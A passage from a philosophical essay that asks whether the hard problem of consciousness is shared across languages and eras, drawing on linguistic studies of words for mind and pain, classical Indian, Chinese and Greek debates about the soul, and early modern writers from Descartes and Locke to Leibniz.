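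Wierzbicka (2016), in *Two levels of verbal communication, universal and culture-specific*, describes a more systematic way to compare languages. She and other linguists look for meanings that are too simple to break down further and that all languages can express exactly, with a word, part of a word or a set phrase. Their list grew from 14 meanings in 1972 to 65 in 2014. The mental ones include "think", "know", "want", "feel", "see" and "hear".

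The linguists then use the list to define more complicated words. Wierzbicka paraphrases someone's mind as a part of the person that people can't see, that is not part of the body, and that allows the person to think and know many things. The closest Danish word, *sind*, has more to do with identity and deep feelings. A Dane can ask whether someone living near the border has a Danish or a German *sind*, and a *sind* can "boil". Speakers of Trinidad Creole took *mine* from the English "mind", but for them a person with a good *mine* is above all a good person. A researcher who asked whether the mind survives death would be asking a different question in each of these languages.

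Wierzbicka also writes that people in all cultures seem to agree that a human being has a visible body and "something else" that people can't see. This is a weaker claim than universal dualism, because people can believe that something is invisible without believing that it is non-physical. Few people, for example, conclude that the wind is non-physical because they can't see it.

"Experience" is not on the list because it has no exact match in many languages. German speakers, for example, choose between *Erfahrung*, roughly what someone learns by living through things, and *Erlebnis*, an episode someone lives through. English speakers use one word for both, and philosophers have extended it to cover how a toothache feels. In her reply to Chalmers, Wierzbicka recommends talking about people in terms of what they think, feel and know, and she wants to use the same simple words to describe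 how humans differ from cats and bats.

Some linguists who study particular languages dispute parts of the list. George van Driem has denied that Nepali has a word for "feel", and Olesya Khanina has denied that Spanish has an exact word for "want". Wierzbicka says her group has answered these objections in detail. Part of their answer is that the list consists of meanings, and one word can have several meanings. The Spanish *querer* can mean "want" or "love", and only the first meaning has to match the one on the list.

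This rule is reasonable, but it should apply to "consciousness" as well. If *querer* counts as a word for "want", then *conscience* should count as a French word for consciousness. The rule should make supposedly untranslatable meanings look less peculiar to English, just as it makes the shared ones look more universal.

### Can there be a pain in a Mandarin speaker's back?

Pain is the usual example in discussions of the hard problem, so differences in how people talk about it could matter more than the lack of an abstract noun for consciousness. Liu and Klein (2020), in *Pain and spatial inclusion*, point out that English speakers can say either "My back hurts", which describes the back, or "There is a pain in my back", which makes the pain sound like an object in a container.

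Saying "There is a pain in" a body part leads to a well-known puzzle. If there is a pain in my fingertip, and my fingertip is in my mouth, it seems to follow that there is a pain in my mouth. Philosophers have used such sentences to argue about what pains are. Liu and Klein think this is a mistake, because Mandarin speakers say the equivalent of "My back hurts" but have no equivalent of "There is a pain in my back". They think this also threatens the view, which Reuter and Sytsma attribute to most English speakers, that pains are things in the body.

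Nie (2021), in *Can a Bodily Theorist of Pain Speak Mandarin?*, checked the claim by searching a large collection of Chinese texts:

| What English speakers can do | Liu and Klein on Mandarin | What Nie found |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pain "in" a body part | Speakers do not usually do this with physical pain | 58 results for "in" followed by a word for pain, including "pain in mouth" |
| Count pains | Ungrammatical | 893 results for "one pain", including "one pain in the left shoulder" |
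| Say that "there is" a pain, or that someone "has" one | Ungrammatical | 1,697 results for a verb that covers both, including "patient has pain" |

These examples refute the claim that Mandarin speakers can't talk this way, but they don't show that such phrases are as natural as in English. Nie accepts that the direct translation of "I have pain" is not idiomatic. The totals also overstate the number of clear examples. Nie notes that some of the results for "in" were unsuitable, and one Mandarin word for pain is also a verb, so "one pain in the left shoulder" could mean that the shoulder suddenly hurt.

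Nie's better argument is that grammar is a poor guide to what people think. Mandarin verbs have no past tense, but Mandarin speakers can talk about the past. British speakers usually treat "toothache" as uncountable, while Americans will say "a toothache", but nobody concludes from this that they think of toothache differently.

A more direct test is to ask people about pain in their own language. In *Where is your pain?*, Kim, Poth and colleagues compared Americans with South Koreans. They suspected that English speakers think of pains as bodily states partly because of how pains feel and partly because of the grammar of pain reports. According to Reuter, they found no major differences between the two groups. So the bodily view of pain is probably not just a quirk of English. But the comparison was about what people think pain is, so it doesn't show whether Koreans or Americans find pain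 hard to explain.

### From words to concepts, and back

People can easily notice things they have no word for. English has no everyday word for the day after tomorrow, as German does, but English speakers still make plans for it. A more relevant example is "colour", which many languages have no word for. Wierzbicka concludes that the concept of colour is not universal, while the linguist Paul Kay thinks it may be. Whoever is right, a person without the general word can still see that blood and grass look different. In the same way, someone with no word for experience can know what a burn feels like.

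People can lack a word for something that is obvious to them. They knew that dropped objects fall long before anyone had a word for gravity. Wilkes would reply that a missing word is more telling when the thing is supposed to be obvious. She is right about tigers, which people need to name because they have to tell them apart from other animals. But people never have a waking moment without experience, so they have less reason to name it.

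A shared word for consciousness also doesn't show that people share the puzzle. Native English speakers all have the word, but they disagree about whether there is a puzzle. Wilkes wondered whether Croatian psychologists worry about svijest as much as English-speaking ones worry about consciousness, but she feared that the dominance of English in science would spoil the data. The same problem arises in any country where people study consciousness from English books, because researchers there who report the puzzle may have learned it along with the vocabulary.

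### The hard problem in simple words

The noun "consciousness" might itself create some of the puzzlement, because it sounds like the name of a thing that must come from somewhere. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Greek thinkers often asked what justice or beauty is, while ancient Chinese philosophers discussed being with words that are basically verbs, meaning "there is" and "there is not". If the hard problem depended on a noun, it should disappear when someone states it with verbs.

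In *Diverging on Terms, Converging on Substance (Reply to Galen Strawson)*, Stevan Harnad uses "feeling" wherever others would write "consciousness". He doubts that a robot could do everything a person can without feeling anything, but he admits he cannot explain why it would need to feel. So changing the word did not remove the puzzle, at least for a scholar who already knew it well.

Irvine thinks that linguistic methods such as Wilkes's and Wierzbicka's deserve further development. One way to develop them would be to put the hard problem to people in words close to those on Wierzbicka's list:

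> Something touches part of someone's body. Because of this, many small things happen inside the body. At the same time, this someone feels something very bad. Some people can know all the small things that happen inside the body. They can know that one thing happens because something else happened before. If they know all this, can they know why this someone feels something? Can the same small things happen inside a body when this someone does not feel anything?

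The first question is about the explanatory gap, and the second is close to the question about zombies. Here "why" is short for "because of what". Both leave the answer open. The word "feel" is therefore enough to state a hard problem about pain, provided that van Driem is wrong about Nepali or that Nepali speakers have another way to say "feel".

The simple version has two weaknesses. A version about colour would have to use "see", which people may take to mean "detect", as in the robot studies. The list also has no word for "physical". People who think that a pain is in the knee may count it among the things that happen inside the body, in which case anyone who knew all those things would already know about the pain. Asking instead about "things that people can see or touch" would exclude the pain, but also the electrical signals in nerves. Without a word for "physical", it is harder to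 ask whether experience is non-physical than to ask whether anyone can explain it.

People can also understand the questions without finding them difficult. A Vezo fisherman might follow every line, answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and find neither puzzling.

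## Did classical Indian, Chinese and Greek thinkers find the mind puzzling?

Philosophers in India, China and Greece argued about the mind many centuries before anyone wrote about the hard problem, so their texts are a good place to look for the intuition outside modern Western philosophy. But many of them were arguing about life after death. As with children's beliefs about the dead mouse, believing that minds are separate from bodies is not the same as having a hard-problem intuition.

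Translation can also make the intuition look more common than it was. A translator who chooses "consciousness" for a Sanskrit, Chinese or Greek word may give a sentence a modern meaning that its author did not intend. The author's examples and the word's role in the argument are safer guides to what the word meant.

### Can earth and water become aware?

The Carvakas, an Indian school that denied any afterlife, accepted only four elements: earth, water, fire and air. Their own writings are almost entirely lost, and fragments survive in the works of their critics (Bronkhorst, 2016, *Who were the Cārvākas?*). In a summary by the fourteenth-century philosopher Mádhava Áchárya, the Carvakas compare the mind to liquor. Just as certain ingredients gain the power to intoxicate when they ferment together, the elements produce *caitanya* when they combine into a body.

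In the English version of Madhava's summary, the elements produce "intelligence", while in Coseru's *Consciousness and Causality* they produce "consciousness". The Carvakas seem to be answering the hard problem if the word is "consciousness", but they are explaining an ability if it is "intelligence". Their other argument in the summary is that people say "I am fat" and "I am lean", which makes sense if the self is the body. This is an argument against belief in a soul and is unrelated to why anything feels the way it does.

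The liquor comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a whole can't have a power that its parts lack, but it doesn't explain how the elements produce awareness. A modern believer in the hard problem would reject the comparison, because intoxication is an effect liquor has on drinkers, and a chemist can explain how liquor causes it.

The seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakirti argued that awareness can't come from a body that has none. According to Coseru, he relied on the principle that things come from things of a similar kind, as calves come from cows and yoghurt comes from milk rather than clay. On this principle, each moment of awareness must come from an earlier one, and the first moment in a new body must come from a previous life.

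*The Buddhist Philosophy of Universal Flux* sets out a version that works by elimination. The first moment of awareness in a foetus might be uncaused, be eternal itself, or come from something eternal such as God, from the material elements, or from another stream of awareness. The Buddhists rejected all but the last option. They argued, for example, that this awareness can't be uncaused, because an uncaused thing would always exist and the awareness begins at a particular time.

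Hayes (1993), in *Dharmakīrti on punarbhava*, shows why Dharmakirti cared about this. He wanted to prove that the Buddha was a trustworthy teacher because he had practised compassion over many lifetimes, which would be impossible if minds died with their bodies. Dharmakirti therefore needed minds to be separable, and he used every argument he could find:

| Dharmakirti's argument | Main weakness |
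|---|---|
| Thought continues when any one of the senses fails, so it does not depend on them | It could depend on another organ, and several Buddhist schools thought it depended on the heart |
| If breathing caused awareness, breathing more would make people more aware | Something can be necessary without more of it having more effect |
| If the whole body caused awareness, losing one atom would end it | A boat can lose a splinter and still float |
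| If disease ended life, a corpse should revive once the disease was gone | Some damage is irreversible |

These arguments are about what the mind depends on. The principle that like comes from like is closer to a hard-problem intuition. Dharmakirti's commentator Manorathanandin came closer still when he argued that without some non-material cause, a sentient being would be no different from a lump of earth.

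But Dharmakirti's examples of non-physical properties are compassion, wisdom, cruelty and delusion, which are traits of character rather than sensations. Coseru reports that Dharmakirti even accepted that pain can sometimes simply result from a wound. He therefore gave the body its largest role in explaining pain, the case modern philosophers find hardest. Coseru describes this pain as having "qualia", but he openly presents this as a modern reconstruction.

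### The mind as matter

The Samkhya school divided reality differently. Ishvarakrishna wrote its oldest surviving text in about the fourth century. He listed 25 constituents of reality, but the basic division is between matter, which includes the mind, and *purusha*, or pure awareness (O'Brien-Kop, 2023, *The hard problem of ‘pure’ consciousness*).

Schweizer (2019), in *Sāṃkhya-Yoga Philosophy and the Mind-Body Problem*, describes the three parts of this material mind. *Manas* sorts sensory input and deliberates about it. *Buddhi*, the intellect, does the higher reasoning. *Ahamkara*, the ego, claims these activities as its own. All three are unconscious until purusha lights them up, which Schweizer compares to sunlight shining through the pattern in a stained-glass window.

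This closely resembles the modern split between function and experience. A material mind could recognise a face, make a decision and think "I" without any awareness, much like a philosophical zombie. Schweizer argues that Samkhya isolates the hard problem better than Descartes did, because Descartes put thinking and awareness together on the non-physical side.

O'Brien-Kop finds an important mismatch between Samkhya and Chalmers. On her reading of Samkhya, the sensations and feelings that puzzle Chalmers belong to the material mind, while purusha has no content and only witnesses. Schweizer would call a toothache a mixture of a material pattern and the consciousness that illuminates it, but O'Brien-Kop would put the whole toothache on the material side. The gap would then lie between the toothache and a witness that doesn't feel it.

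Ishvarakrishna's reasons for believing in purusha don't settle the disagreement. He argued that complex things exist for the sake of something else, that matter needs an overseer, that someone must be there to experience it, and that people strive for liberation. The appeal to an experiencer could express a hard-problem intuition, but he did not argue that perception would otherwise be unexplained. He aimed to end suffering by teaching people that they are the witness rather than the suffering mind. Samkhya is still the best ancient candidate for the modern split, because it separates awareness from intelligence as well as from the body.

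It also shows how much a translator's choice of word can affect what readers understand. In Samkhya, buddhi is the intellect, and it is made of matter. Dharmakirti used the same word when he considered the objection that buddhi depends on the body, and Hayes translates it there as "consciousness". An English reader could easily conclude that Dharmakirti was defending the independence of something like purusha.

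### A blade and its sharpness

Chinese writers argued about whether the *shen*, or spirit, survives death. *The Development of the Chinese Doctrine of the Nonidentity and Inseparability* (2018) traces the discussion back to Huan Tan and Wang Chong, whose views attracted little interest at court. By the time of Fan Zhen (c. 450–515), Emperor Wu of Liang was promoting Buddhism and had made the question political.

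In *Shenmie lun*, Fan answers an imaginary critic who objects that the spirit has *zhi*, which can mean knowledge or awareness, and the body doesn't, so the two can't be one thing. Fan replies that the body is the spirit's substance and the spirit is the body's function. He compares them to a blade and its sharpness, which have different names, and says nobody has heard of sharpness outlasting the blade.

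Fan's real opponents attacked the comparison. Xiao Chen pointed out that a blade can lose its sharpness through use and still exist, and argued that body and spirit need not perish together either. This shows that a body can exist without a spirit, which Fan could accept, but not that a spirit can exist without a body. Xiao Chen's argument from dreams better supports that second claim. A sleeping body is unaware, yet the sleeper sees things, which he took as a sign that the spirit had wandered off. Shen Yue objected that only the edge of a knife is sharp, whereas spirit is not confined to one part of the body.

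Fan's critic also makes a deeper objection. He argues that if people are made of stuff like wood, they must have something extra, because they have zhi and wood doesn't. Fan replies that people aren't made of stuff like wood, since human material has zhi by nature and wood doesn't. He doesn't explain why, and the critic never asks how *any* material could have it.

Later in the dialogue, the critic asks whether the hands are part of the spirit too. Fan says they are, since they can feel pain and itching, though they can't judge right and wrong, which requires the heart. In his view, perceiving and thinking are the same activity, but thinking is deeper. Fan therefore treated pain, modern philosophers' favourite example of consciousness, as the simple case.

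### Did early Chinese writers separate the heart from the body?

Fan wrote after Buddhism had reached China, so his critic may have learned to separate spirit from body from Indian sources. In *The Prevalence of Mind–Body Dualism in Early China* (2011), Edward Slingerland and Maciej Chudek examined earlier texts, from before the Warring States period ended in 221 BCE, to see how writers used the word *xin*, which means both heart and mind. Writers regularly contrasted the xin, but no other organ, with the physical body. During the Warring States period, they linked the xin less with emotion and increasingly treated it as the only site of higher thinking. Slingerland and Chudek concluded that the word's meaning had shifted towards a way of thinking that people everywhere share.

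They were arguing against the view that early Chinese thinkers were holists. The dissertation *How To Live A Good Life And Afterlife* calls this view a widespread truism among scholars of China. In *Mind and body in early China*, Slingerland rejects the strong version, that the early Chinese saw no qualitative difference between mind and body, and attributes a "weak" dualism to everyone.

Esther Klein and Colin Klein argued in *Did the Chinese Have a Change of Heart?* (2012) that genre largely explains the change over time, that Slingerland and Chudek's measure of dualism could mislead, and that scholars disagree sharply about when the texts were written. The objection about genre is serious, because later texts will naturally say more about thinking if more of them are philosophical essays, even if nobody's idea of the heart has changed. *Body and Mind in Early China and Greece*, another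 comparison of ancient metaphors, adds texts from technical traditions that Slingerland's survey of metaphors leaves out.

The objections about genre and dating mainly weaken the evidence for the trend. If writers in any period regularly contrasted the xin with the body, they recognised some difference between the two, which casts doubt on strong holism. But the contrast doesn't establish even substance dualism, since English speakers contrast brains with brawn while knowing that the brain is part of the body.

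In any case, the trend is poor evidence that these writers had hard-problem intuitions. As they distinguished the xin more sharply from the rest of the body, they associated it more with reasoning and less with emotion. If felt experience had puzzled them, we would expect them to distinguish the xin by its role in feeling at least as much as by its role in thinking.

### Why doesn't a mirror see?

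Plato's *Phaedo*, from the fourth century BCE, describes the last hours of Socrates, who argues that his soul will survive. His friend Simmias suggests that the soul might be like the attunement of a lyre, which is invisible and seems almost divine but disappears when someone smashes the lyre. Socrates replies that the soul existed before the body, whereas an attunement can't exist before its lyre. He adds that one lyre can be better tuned than another, but no soul is more of a soul than another. He also argues that the soul can oppose the body, as when a thirsty person refuses to drink, while an attunement can't oppose its own strings.

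Simmias and Socrates are arguing about whether the soul survives death and whether it rules the body. Socrates later complains that a physical explanation of an action leaves out the person's reason for it. Someone could describe the bones and sinews that allow him to sit in prison, he says, without mentioning the real cause, which is that he thought it right to stay. He also recalls wondering as a young man whether people think with their blood or their brain, but he doesn't ask why thinking or seeing feels like anything.

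Democritus, an older contemporary of Plato, explained tastes by the shapes of atoms. Sharp flavours came from small, angular atoms and sweet ones from round atoms. Theophrastus, who studied under Aristotle, accused him of contradicting himself by saying that tastes are only effects on the person who tastes, yet giving each taste its own shape, even though the same food can seem sweet to one person and bitter to another. Theophrastus's objection concerns where tastes are located, much like the recent survey questions about whether red is in the tomato, and he does not argue that atoms could never produce a sensation.

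Other Greek objections come closer. Democritus said that people see because an image forms in the eye. Aristotle found it strange that Democritus never asked why the eye sees when other reflecting things don't. Empedocles thought perception happens when particles fit into pores in the sense organs. Theophrastus replied that particles also fit into the pores of lifeless things, and asked how living things differ. Both critics noticed that a proposed mechanism could operate without any perception.

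Aristotle raised the point again in *On the Soul*. A smell affects the air as well as the nose, but the air doesn't smell anything, so he asked what smelling is besides being affected. A modern reader could take this question for the hard problem. Aristotle answered briefly that smelling is a kind of perceiving, and moved on.

Aristotle could move on because his general theory left little room for a gap between soul and body. He thought the soul is related to the body roughly as sight is to the eye, and that asking whether they are one is like asking whether wax and its shape are one. Caston explains in *Aristotle’s Psychology* that Aristotle treated living things as the best examples of natural objects. If nature already includes things that perceive, a student of nature has to describe perception but doesn't have to explain how it arises from something lifeless.

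### Can laughing people come from atoms that don't laugh?

The Roman poet Lucretius, writing in the first century BCE, thought, like the Carvakas, that everything consists of matter and that nobody survives death. He also thought that atoms have no sensation, so he had to explain how sensation could arise from them. In the second book of *On the Nature of Things*, he says that his readers find this hard to believe because stones, wood and earth don't start to feel when someone mixes them together.

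He replies that the atoms must have the right sizes, shapes, movements and positions. He points to worms that appear in wet, rotting earth and to grass that becomes cattle, which become human flesh. He adds that if people could feel only because their atoms feel, they could laugh only because their atoms laugh, and the atoms would presumably also discuss what they themselves are made of. He explains pain as a disturbance of atoms from their places in the body, and pleasure as their return.

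This is the clearest sign in any of these texts that a writer expected people to resist a physical account of sensation. People in all three traditions noticed that most matter feels nothing and wanted to know what makes a living body different. Manorathanandin wrote about a lump of earth, Fan's critic about wood, and Lucretius about stones, wood and earth. The similarity fits Chalmers's idea that problem intuitions have a widely shared basis.

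Lucretius's puzzle is close to the hard problem but not quite the same. His readers could be satisfied by learning which arrangements of atoms produce sensation, whereas a modern believer in the hard problem would still ask why those arrangements feel like anything. His example of worms arising from mud is also as much about life as about sensation. Readers who doubted that insentient mud could become a worm may have found growth and movement, which biologists have since explained, just as mysterious as sensation.

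### Is the mind-body problem ancient?

In "Why Isn't the Mind-Body Problem Ancient?", Wallace Matson (1966) argued that the Greeks had no mind-body problem. They had a concept of mind, and some thought a mind could leave its body. But from Homer to Aristotle, when they drew a line between mind and body, they put sense perception on the side of the body. Nobody would then ask how the body produces sensations in a separate mind. Matson added that the question is almost impossible to ask in Greek, because the language had no word for a sensation in the modern philosopher's sense.

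Caston (1997), in *Epiphenomenalisms, Ancient and Modern*, finds more continuity between ancient and modern thought. Epiphenomenalists think that bodily events cause mental events but mental events cause nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Caston, describes debates among Aristotle's successors about whether mental events have effects, and these strongly resemble modern ones. The attunement theory raises the issue because a lyre's tuning depends on its strings but doesn't move them.

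Caston's evidence refutes the claim that the ancients had no mind-body problem of any kind. But it concerns whether the mind has effects, which is a different question from why the body has experiences. On the second question, Matson is mostly right that the Greeks placed perception in the body, though he understates their curiosity about it. Aristotle and Theophrastus held this view and still asked why some bodies perceive and others don't.

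Peter King extended Matson's question in *Why isn't the mind-body problem medieval?* The answer again depends on what "mind-body problem" means. *Thomist anthropology and the problem of causal interface*, for instance, uses the term for the mystery of how an immaterial mind could affect a body. Pasnau explains in *Mind and Hylomorphism* that later medieval philosophers gave the soul two roles, as the form that makes a body human and as a mind. They therefore debated separately why a human being needs such a form and what the mind is like.

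Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, thought that the intellect works without any bodily organ but that seeing and feeling belong to soul and body together. He argued that the intellect must be immaterial because it can understand every kind of body. He gave no such argument for pain or colour. His view is almost the opposite of that of Chalmers, who thinks experiences such as these are harder to explain physically than intellectual abilities are.

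In a famous medieval thought experiment, the Persian philosopher Avicenna (died 1037) imagined a man whom God creates fully grown, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. The man sees, hears and feels nothing, yet according to Avicenna he would know that he exists without knowing that he has a body. Avicenna concluded that the self is not the body. Some English versions describe the man as "conscious" of himself, which makes the story sound like an argument about experience. But the argument depends on removing every sight, sound and touch, the experiences that modern philosophers find hardest to explain.

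## Is the modern concept of consciousness a product of the seventeenth century?

Avicenna's translators can call the floating man "conscious" because English acquired a word for awareness of one's own mind in the seventeenth century. In the same period, philosophers began to describe matter as nothing but particles with size, shape and motion. Either change could have helped create the hard problem. The new word made it easier to talk about awareness in general, and the new physics made colours, tastes and pains hard to place in the physical world.

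### From shared secrets to private thoughts

The Latin noun *conscientia*, adjective *conscius* and verb *conscio* originally concerned knowledge shared with someone else. Hennig (2007), in *Cartesian Conscientia*, adds that this other person was often a witness. In medieval law *conscientia* could also mean approval, so monks were forbidden to leave a monastery without the *conscientia* of their superiors. For Christian writers such as Augustine, the witness became an inner conscience that only God could inspect. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes still defined people as "conscious" of a fact when two or more of them knew it together. He regarded talk of being conscious of one's own secret thoughts as a metaphor.

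In 1641 Descartes defined thought as everything in us that we are immediately *conscius* of, including sensing and imagining as well as reasoning. His follower Louis de La Forge used the French *conscience* for the inner feeling by which the mind notices whatever it does or undergoes. Neither meant the word in its moral sense. *Seventeenth-Century Theories of Consciousness* (2010), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins the modern history of the concept with Descartes.

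Historians disagree about how much Descartes changed the meaning of *conscientia*. Udo Thiel thinks he took the idea of a moral conscience and dropped the moral part, keeping the knowledge of one's own actions that moral judgment requires. Barth (2016), in *Consciousness in Early Modern Philosophy*, objects that Descartes would then have needed to tell his readers he was using the word in a new way, and he never did. Barth thinks educated readers already knew an ancient Roman use of *conscientia* for knowledge of one's own thoughts and feelings, and Descartes merely brought it into the philosophy of mind. This explains why he gave no warning better than Thiel's view does. If Barth is right, the idea of knowing one's own mind is older than the seventeenth century.

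Étienne Balibar credits the modern concept to John Locke instead. According to *Socialism or Balibarism*, a review in Radical Philosophy of his book on Locke and the "invention of consciousness", Balibar points out that Descartes hardly ever used the noun. Locke made it central in a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, where he argued that consciousness makes someone the same person over time, and so responsible for what they did earlier.

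Ralph Cudworth introduced the word "consciousness" into English philosophy in 1678, before Locke used it. He used it to translate a Greek term from Plotinus and to argue against Descartes. He wrote that a sleeping geometer still has all his theorems "some way in him", so the soul must contain more than it is conscious of.

Locke's French translator, Pierre Coste, struggled to translate "consciousness" because *conscience* already meant a moral conscience. In his translation of 1700 he rendered the word differently in different passages, and sometimes wrote *con-science*, with a hyphen. Poggi (2015), in *Apperception, appercevoir, s’appercevoir de*, quotes another translator who admitted in 1745 that he had been afraid to use *conscience* and had written *sentiment* instead. Leibniz, whose English was poor, relied on Coste's version when he wrote his reply to Locke, in which he coined the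 French noun *apperception*.

All this effort went into naming people's awareness of their own mental states. Rozemond's review of Thiel's *The Early Modern Subject* (2011) notes that the period's discussions of consciousness make no reference to "what it's like". Lähteenmäki (2021), in *Consciousness in Early Modern Philosophy and Science*, agrees that this idea is virtually absent, and adds that philosophers mostly used consciousness to explain other things, such as personal identity. Few treated it as needing explanation. In 1728 Charles Mein anonymously published the first work devoted to the topic, which ran to 90 pages. He began by remarking that everyone thinks they can take in their own consciousness at a single glance and sees no point in inquiring further. If he described his contemporaries correctly, they found consciousness obvious rather than puzzling.

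### How did sweetness become a problem?

Physics probably mattered more than vocabulary. Galileo argued in 1623 that tastes, smells and colours would disappear if there were no living creatures to perceive them. Descartes and many others also tried to explain the physical world without such qualities. Honey illustrates how this could make experience look left over:

1. Honey consists of particles that have only size, shape, position and motion.
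2. Sweetness, as people taste it, does not seem to be any of these. The honey itself has only particles that affect the tongue in a certain way.
3. The honey still tastes sweet to someone, so the sweetness must be in the taster.
4. The taster's tongue, nerves and brain also consist of particles that have only size, shape, position and motion.
5. So the sweetness does not seem to be in the brain either.

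The first three steps cause no trouble for a philosopher who can locate sweetness outside the physical world. Descartes could, because he thought a sensation was both a mechanical event in the body and an appearance in an immaterial mind. He had to explain how the two were connected, but he did not have to find sweetness in the brain. Philosophers who accept the same physics but reject the immaterial mind can't locate sweetness in either.

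Hobbes, one of these philosophers, accepted that colours, sounds and smells are a "seeming" or "fancy" in the perceiver. He concluded that the seeming must itself be a motion, because motion produces only motion. As Lähteenmäki remarks, he did not help his readers understand how a seeming could be a motion.

Cudworth complained that materialists were "sometimes indeed a little Troubled" by how thinking seems to the thinker, but then dismissed it as mere fancy, as though fancy were less real than motion. Lähteenmäki suggests that Cudworth may have been the first philosopher to object that materialists leave this out. Cudworth opposed materialism and may have described its defenders unfairly, but if he was right, some of them felt the puzzle even though their theory gave them good reason to deny it.

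The new physics also gave philosophers an example of behaviour without awareness. In 1676 Antoine Dilly, another follower of Descartes, argued that a dog could not pick out its master from a hundred similar men unless it was aware of seeing him. He therefore denied that dogs really see, since he thought they were machines in which one body pushes another. A dog that greets its master with nothing in its mind is close to a philosophical zombie, though Dilly thought all ordinary dogs were like this. His dog also lacks all thought, whereas the modern zombie lacks only experience.

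A physicalist can reject the second step of the argument about honey. It assumes that if sweetness were a motion, it would seem like one to the person tasting it, and Hobbes had no reason to accept that. The first step is out of date, because physicists have since added properties such as electric charge to the list. If the puzzle depended on the seventeenth-century list, it should have faded when physicists abandoned that list, but philosophers restated the puzzle for whatever properties physicists recognise. The puzzle may depend instead on the more general habit of describing matter without mentioning how anything looks, tastes or feels.

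### Locke's limits and Collins's rose

Locke gave the clearest early statement of an explanatory gap. He wrote in the *Essay* that, as far as people can conceive, motion can produce only motion, so when they say that it produces pleasure, pain or the idea of a colour, they go beyond what they understand and have to attribute the effect to God. Hobbes had used almost the same principle to conclude that sensations are motions.

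Locke's argument is about pleasure, pain, colours and sounds, and he did not need the word "consciousness" to make it, so a historian who traced only that word could miss it. Barth makes the same point about method, noting that philosophers of the period often discussed what we would call consciousness under other names, such as "perception".

In present-day terms, Locke had the epistemic intuition but not the metaphysical one. He thought that neither intuition nor proof could settle whether matter can think, and he did not conclude that experience is non-physical. Hamou argues that Locke even thought the human soul was probably material.

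Locke may not have thought experience was a special case, either. He found it just as hard to understand how the parts of a solid body hold together, or how one body passes its motion to another. Scientists have since explained why solids hold together, and if Locke had known this, he might have expected them to explain pain too. Someone who believes in the hard problem thinks that explaining pain is a different kind of problem.

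Locke's doubts set off a long dispute about whether matter can think. In an exchange of letters that began in 1707, Samuel Clarke argued that a brain has many separate parts while a consciousness is a single thing, so no arrangement of matter could be conscious. Anthony Collins replied that the particles of a brain might think together even if none can think alone, just as the particles of a rose together produce a scent that none can produce alone.

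Collins's reply resembles the Carvakas' comparison with liquor and has the same weakness, since a scent is an effect on someone who can already smell. But Clarke's argument was not really about felt quality, because it would apply equally to a mind that did arithmetic and felt nothing.

### What is missing from Leibniz's mill?

In the *Monadology*, written in 1714, Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine built so that it could think, feel and perceive, and then to imagine it enlarged in proportion until they could walk inside, as if into a mill. He wrote that they would find parts pushing one another, but never anything to explain a perception.

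Leibniz was writing here about perception, which he had defined three paragraphs earlier as a passing state in which a single, simple thing represents many things at once (quoted in Poggi). He distinguished perception from apperception, or consciousness, and criticised Descartes's followers for ignoring perceptions that nobody notices. Philosophers nevertheless often read the passage as an early version of the hard problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on consciousness, for instance, describes a visitor who walks through an enlarged brain and sees no conscious thoughts.

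Leibniz's favourite example of unnoticed perception was the roar of the sea. He argued that to hear it, people must perceive the sound of each wave, although they would not notice any one wave alone. A visitor to the mill could not find even one of these perceptions. The mill example therefore applies to felt quality, because the machine is imagined as feeling, but it applies equally to unconscious representation.

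On the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours, Leibniz thought he could explain consciousness. In his account, small perceptions combine until they stand out from the background, and at some point the mind notices them. But he thought no mechanism could explain how something made of parts could represent anything. Chalmers ranks these difficulties in almost the opposite order, and counts the ability to integrate information among the easy problems.

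A visitor to the mill today might work out how a pattern of moving parts represented the sound of a wave, as an engineer can with a computer, and still wonder whether the mill heard anything. People may have started to read the example as an argument about experience only after they got used to machines that could calculate, remember and recognise things.

### From brain molecules to bats

By the second half of the nineteenth century, scientists were stating the puzzle in nearly its modern form. In 1868 the physicist John Tyndall asked an audience to suppose that love goes with a right-handed spiral motion of the molecules in the brain, and hate with a left-handed one. He said that scientists would then know which motion went with which feeling, but not why. Four years later the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond argued that nobody would ever be able to explain why a person feels pain, tastes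 something sweet or sees red, even if they knew the position and motion of every particle in that person's brain.

Tyndall and du Bois-Reymond used feelings and sensations as their examples, rather than reasoning or the unity of the self, and neither was trying to prove that anyone has a soul. Philosophers later supplied the terms. Thomas Nagel tied consciousness to "what it is like" in a 1974 article that used bats as its example, Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" in 1983, and Chalmers named the hard problem in 1995.

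"Qualia", the philosophers' term for felt qualities, is also recent. Tim Crane, in *The Origins of Qualia* (2000), traces its present use to the twentieth century, and C. I. Lewis did much to introduce the word in 1929. Du Bois-Reymond had described the puzzle more than fifty years earlier, using red and sweetness as examples, so people could state it without the term.

Attempts to explain the puzzle away changed in a similar direction. Chalmers lists several, including Immanuel Kant's 1781 argument that an illusion makes the self seem to be a simple substance. This argument is closer to Clarke's worry about unity than to a worry about sensations such as toothache. In 1956, U. T. Place instead attributed dualist intuitions about consciousness to a mistake people make when describing their experiences.

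### Did the period invent the puzzle or help people to state it?

Balibar's talk of invention might suggest that seventeenth-century philosophers created the problem. If they did, people who knew neither their vocabulary nor their physics should not have had it. If they only made an older puzzle easier to state, we should find earlier attempts to express it in less suitable words.

Lucretius seems to be such a case, since he expected his readers to doubt that sensation could come from atoms that feel nothing. But he thought atoms have no colour, taste or smell, so he already had something like the seventeenth-century picture of matter. The Indian and Chinese writers who contrasted living beings with earth and wood are better evidence that the puzzle is older, because their contrast doesn't depend on any theory of particles.

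The most plausible account is that people were already asking how living bodies could feel, and that mechanism made the question much harder because it removed colour and warmth from matter as well as feeling. The new word for consciousness mattered less, since Locke and Leibniz could state their difficulties without it.

Historians could test this account by searching letters, sermons and medical books for people who wondered how flesh can feel. If such remarks appeared in each place only after the new physics arrived there, that would suggest the new physics gave rise to the puzzle. The puzzle would seem to be older if the remarks were also common among people who still believed that qualities such as sweetness are in objects themselves. Seventeenth-century universities would be a good place to look, because their scholars disagreed about physics but wrote the same Latin. An absence of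 such remarks would be harder to interpret, since most surviving older texts are by authors with other concerns, such as whether the soul is immortal.

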